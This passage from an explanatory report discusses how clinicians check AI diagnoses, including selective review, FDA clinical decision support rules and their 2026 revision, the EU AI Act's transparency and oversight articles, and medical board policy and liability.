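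Selective review could make clinicians more or less vigilant. They may pay more attention because the cases they get contain more errors. In the common acute cases tested by Qiu and colleagues, reviewers would have found a wrong diagnosis in about 31% of cases instead of 16%. In MASAI, a radiologist who saw a low risk score knew before looking at the mammogram that cancer was unlikely, and the researchers wanted this to influence her. It could reduce false alarms, but it could also make her look less carefully at the rare low-scoring mammogram that shows cancer.

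Sensitivity rose in the MASAI trial, which is reassuring about radiologists' vigilance during that period. But the trial doesn't settle whether they became worse at reading on their own, because it measured radiologists working with AI and recruited women for about 20 months, which may be too short for skills to fade. To find out, researchers would have to test the same radiologists without AI before and after a long period of using it.

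A hospital can reduce both risks by having clinicians check some of the automatically accepted cases, mixed in with the rest and unmarked. In the invented example with 600 accepted diagnoses, checking 60 of them at 60 seconds each would add an hour of work. Clinicians would keep seeing ordinary cases, and the hospital would learn how often the accepted diagnoses are wrong.

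## What law and professional duty require clinicians to check

Hospitals that want to shorten or skip the check on an AI diagnosis also have to consider the law and their clinicians' professional duties. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, and state medical boards regulate the doctors who use it. In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on developers and hospitals. None of these rules specifies how long a check should take or how many errors it should catch.

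### When US law treats software as a device

Software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device in the US, so its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from this rule. The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four conditions, and software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all of them:

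1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its developer intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she makes a decision about a patient.

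The fourth condition is the closest US device law comes to requiring an explanation, but a developer can still sell an opaque model as a device if it meets the FDA's requirements. The condition also concerns what the developer intends, so a product can satisfy it even if clinicians accept every recommendation without reviewing it. When software meets all four conditions, the FDA does not oversee it as a device, so patients depend more on the clinician's review and on any testing the hospital does.

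Imaging software fails the first condition, however well it explains its output. In the US, software that outlined consolidation on the film of the man with a cough and a fever would be a device, and so would a program that listed possible diagnoses for a photograph of a mole. The fourth condition therefore makes no difference to most of the imaging systems that researchers have tested with heat maps. It matters more for software that works from text and numbers, including a radiologist's written report, which the FDA counts as medical information.

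Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it lists every laboratory value behind the alert. Similarly, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if the prediction were for the next 24 hours.

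### What developers have to show, and what changed in 2026

In both its 2022 guidance and the 2026 revision, the FDA recommends that developers give clinicians four kinds of information to meet the fourth condition:

- the purpose of the software, and the users and patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and why they are relevant
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the patients in the data and the results of validation studies
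- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs.

Only the last of these has to appear with each patient's result. The developer can put the rest in the product's labeling, which a doctor might read once. At four words a second, a doctor would need about eight minutes to read a 2,000-word document, but more than five hours to read 75 words for each of 1,000 patients.

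Ghassemi and other critics of explanations also want doctors to have much of this information. But the FDA adds that a clinician will understand a recommendation better if she can see how the software applied its logic to her patient, which is closer to the case for explanations.

The 2026 revision relaxed some of the rules:

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis or recommendation | Fails the third condition | Still fails it, but the FDA will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
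| A risk score for a disease | Fails the third condition | The FDA will not enforce device requirements in some cases, such as long-term cardiovascular risk |
| Use in urgent decisions | Fails the third and fourth conditions | Fails the fourth condition |
| Description of the algorithm | Its logic or methods | The general approach, in as much detail as suits the user, with the most relevant information first |

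The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially "non-device", which is slightly too generous. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras, says that such software still fails the third condition, but the agency chooses not to enforce the rules. A developer in that position has less protection than one whose product Congress excluded, because the FDA could change its enforcement policy.

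In 2022, the FDA justified its stricter rule by arguing that clinicians are more likely to accept an answer without considering other information when it is given alone than when it is in a list. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, however, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses more often when those diagnoses came first in a list. The result comes from only a few cases, but it suggests that the FDA gave up less protection by relaxing the rule in 2026 than its earlier reasoning implied.

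Lawyers have challenged the FDA's approach on other grounds. King & Spalding's *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) objected that the agency had added requirements to the third condition that the statute does not contain. The 2026 revision partly answers this, since it no longer excludes urgent decisions under that condition. Cooley complains that the FDA supports its concern about overreliance with a single article from 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. That is thin support, but more recent experiments have shown that clinicians often follow wrong AI advice. Most of those experiments did not test whether urgency makes the problem worse, which is the FDA's reason for treating urgent decisions differently.

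### One product on each side of the line

Two of the FDA's examples show how the fourth condition works. In the first, software lists treatment options from clinical guidelines for a patient with end-stage kidney disease, using the patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details. It identifies the guidelines and the inputs, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and reports any missing data. The decision is not urgent. The FDA does not regard this software as a device.

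A doctor can check the software's output without working out how the software arrived at it. If the software has matched an option to a patient because of a heart condition, she can look for that condition in the chart and then read what the guideline recommends. She still has to decide whether the guideline suits this patient.

In the second example, software reads a woman's medical record and latest mammography report and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The labeling covers its purpose, its users and its patients, and again the decision is not urgent. But the FDA classes it as a device for three reasons:

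- The doctor can't tell which information the software takes from the record or the report.
- She has no details about the data, such as the mix of sites, breast density and ethnicity, so she can't judge whether the results apply to her patients.
- She can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

If the developer supplied all this information, the same software might avoid regulation as a device without becoming any more accurate. Only the third item explains the individual recommendation. A list of influential variables could satisfy a reader without accurately reflecting how the model works, and the FDA's recommendations include no test of whether it does.

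Under the rule, showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation is supposed to let them review it independently. But in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians still did much worse with biased models, even though the explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability tests to find out whether they meet the fourth condition. A useful test would include wrong recommendations and count how many clinicians reject.

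### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before it goes on sale. EU device rules require this assessment for most diagnostic software.

Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that the organization using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its performance for particular groups of patients and any features that help explain its output. The words "where applicable" allow for a system that gives only a prediction, provided users can still interpret it properly.

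Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of the risk of overreliance, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. This lets a radiologist reject a diagnosis, but the article doesn't specify how thoroughly she must check each one. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where it generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

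Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but it is of little use for checking a diagnosis. People who believe a decision based on certain high-risk systems has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organization that made it to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers a list of uses that the Act keeps separate from regulated products. The list includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary diagnostic devices, so a patient whose X-ray was read with AI would usually have no claim.

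Even where the right applies, a patient and a clinician need different explanations. The man with a cough might learn that software marked an area low in his right lung, that a radiologist agreed, and that his doctor prescribed antibiotics because of the X-ray and his fever. That would help him understand how the hospital reached its decision and challenge it. But he would receive this explanation after the decision, and it would not have helped the radiologist judge whether the marked area was consolidation.

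These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments that took effect that month moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for separately listed uses, including emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for devices could change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 that most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to them directly.

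### What medical boards expect of doctors

US medical boards ask more of the individual doctor than the FDA does. In April 2024, their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted a policy titled *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under the policy, the physician is "ultimately responsible" for her use of AI and accountable for any harm. An article on JD Supra points out that the policy is not binding, but the federation's member boards can discipline doctors. Some have taken a similar position. The New Mexico Medical Board (2025), for example, announced that it would continue to hold its licensees responsible for the care they provide when they use AI.

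The federation expects a doctor to have a reason whether she follows the AI or overrides it. If she follows a recommendation without a reason, she may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she overrides a recommendation, she should record why and be prepared to defend her decision. She also can't ignore a result the software has produced, because the record has to show how she used it. Failing to apply human judgment to any AI output is a breach of professional duty.

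An explanation can shorten this work but can't remove it. Suppose a doctor takes 60 seconds to check a prediction: 15 to compare it with her own view, 30 to find the evidence and 15 to record her reasons. An explanation that takes ten seconds to read and halves the search cuts the total to 55 seconds. Even if it removed the search, the check would still take 40. The saving can disappear when the doctor has to confirm everything, as in the pilot where physicians edited little of the AI's reports but didn't clearly save time.

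The FSMB policy does not forbid opaque models. A doctor who uses one doesn't have to describe its workings step by step, but the FSMB still expects her to give a "reasonable interpretation" of how it reached its output and to explain why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care. It is fair to ask her to justify her decision, because she can support a diagnosis of pneumonia with the chest X-ray, the fever and the white cell count. Interpreting the model honestly is harder, because researchers who study these models often can't tell what drove a particular prediction. A doctor who copies the software's list of risk factors into the record may be repeating an explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its output. That explanation might help her defend herself before a board even if it didn't help her check the diagnosis.

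Doctors may also be unable to do what the policy expects. Ashoo thinks the federation's position made sense in 2024 but questions it in light of later research. In the study where junior clinicians caught few of GPT-4o's false statements, 13% caught none, and the group did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. A sense of responsibility was evidently not enough to make them notice errors, although the cases were simulated and experienced doctors might have done better.

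Ashoo divides checking a written AI answer into three steps. The doctor confirms that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI claims, then that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and then that its conclusion follows from the evidence and suits the patient. A direct link to the right passage makes the first step quick. It helps much less with the other two, which take longer and depend on the doctor's own knowledge.

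### Who is liable when the AI is wrong

Law360 reports that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, criticized the policy in May 2024 for making the physician "solely liable" for harm. He argued that responsibility should lie with whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. The policy does not use the word "solely". Under it, a hospital should also train doctors in the tools it selects, give them performance reports and review the tools regularly. But medical boards have no power over software companies, so they can enforce only the doctor's share.

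Ehrenfeld's principle fits the evidence on how models fail, because some faults show up only in results from many patients. If the law held a radiologist responsible for those faults too, she would be liable for errors she could not detect.

Evidence about how courts would treat these cases comes mostly from experiments with members of the public. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice did not similarly soften their judgment.

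A later experiment on missed diagnoses, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), found that participants were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had detected the abnormality the radiologist missed than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to accept doubtful flags, even ones she thinks are wrong. A stored image with a contour around the missed cancer might further strengthen the case against her. The cases were hypothetical, though, and real juries also hear from expert witnesses.

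### Whether anyone can hand over the check

*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026), a theory paper on AI and organizations, argues that when an output takes a lot of work to verify or responsibility for it is hard to transfer, an organization will keep control of review and sign-off even if outside software does the work. The paper offers this as a set of propositions and does not test it on hospitals, but diagnosis fits both conditions. A hospital can buy software that reads a film in seconds, but it still needs a licensed doctor to sign the report.

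The federation's rule that a doctor must apply judgment to every AI output limits how far hospitals can reduce checking by selecting cases. Read literally, the rule prohibits the simplest form of selective review, which leaves diagnoses above a confidence threshold unchecked. The Swedish mammography trial and g-AMIE would both comply, because a doctor reviewed every case.

The boards may revise this position. In 2026, the federation set up a workgroup to review its 2024 policy and draft recommendations or model guidelines. According to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, the group will focus particularly on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. It will also examine the "regulatory sandboxes" that some states have proposed or introduced, which let companies test new services under modified rules.
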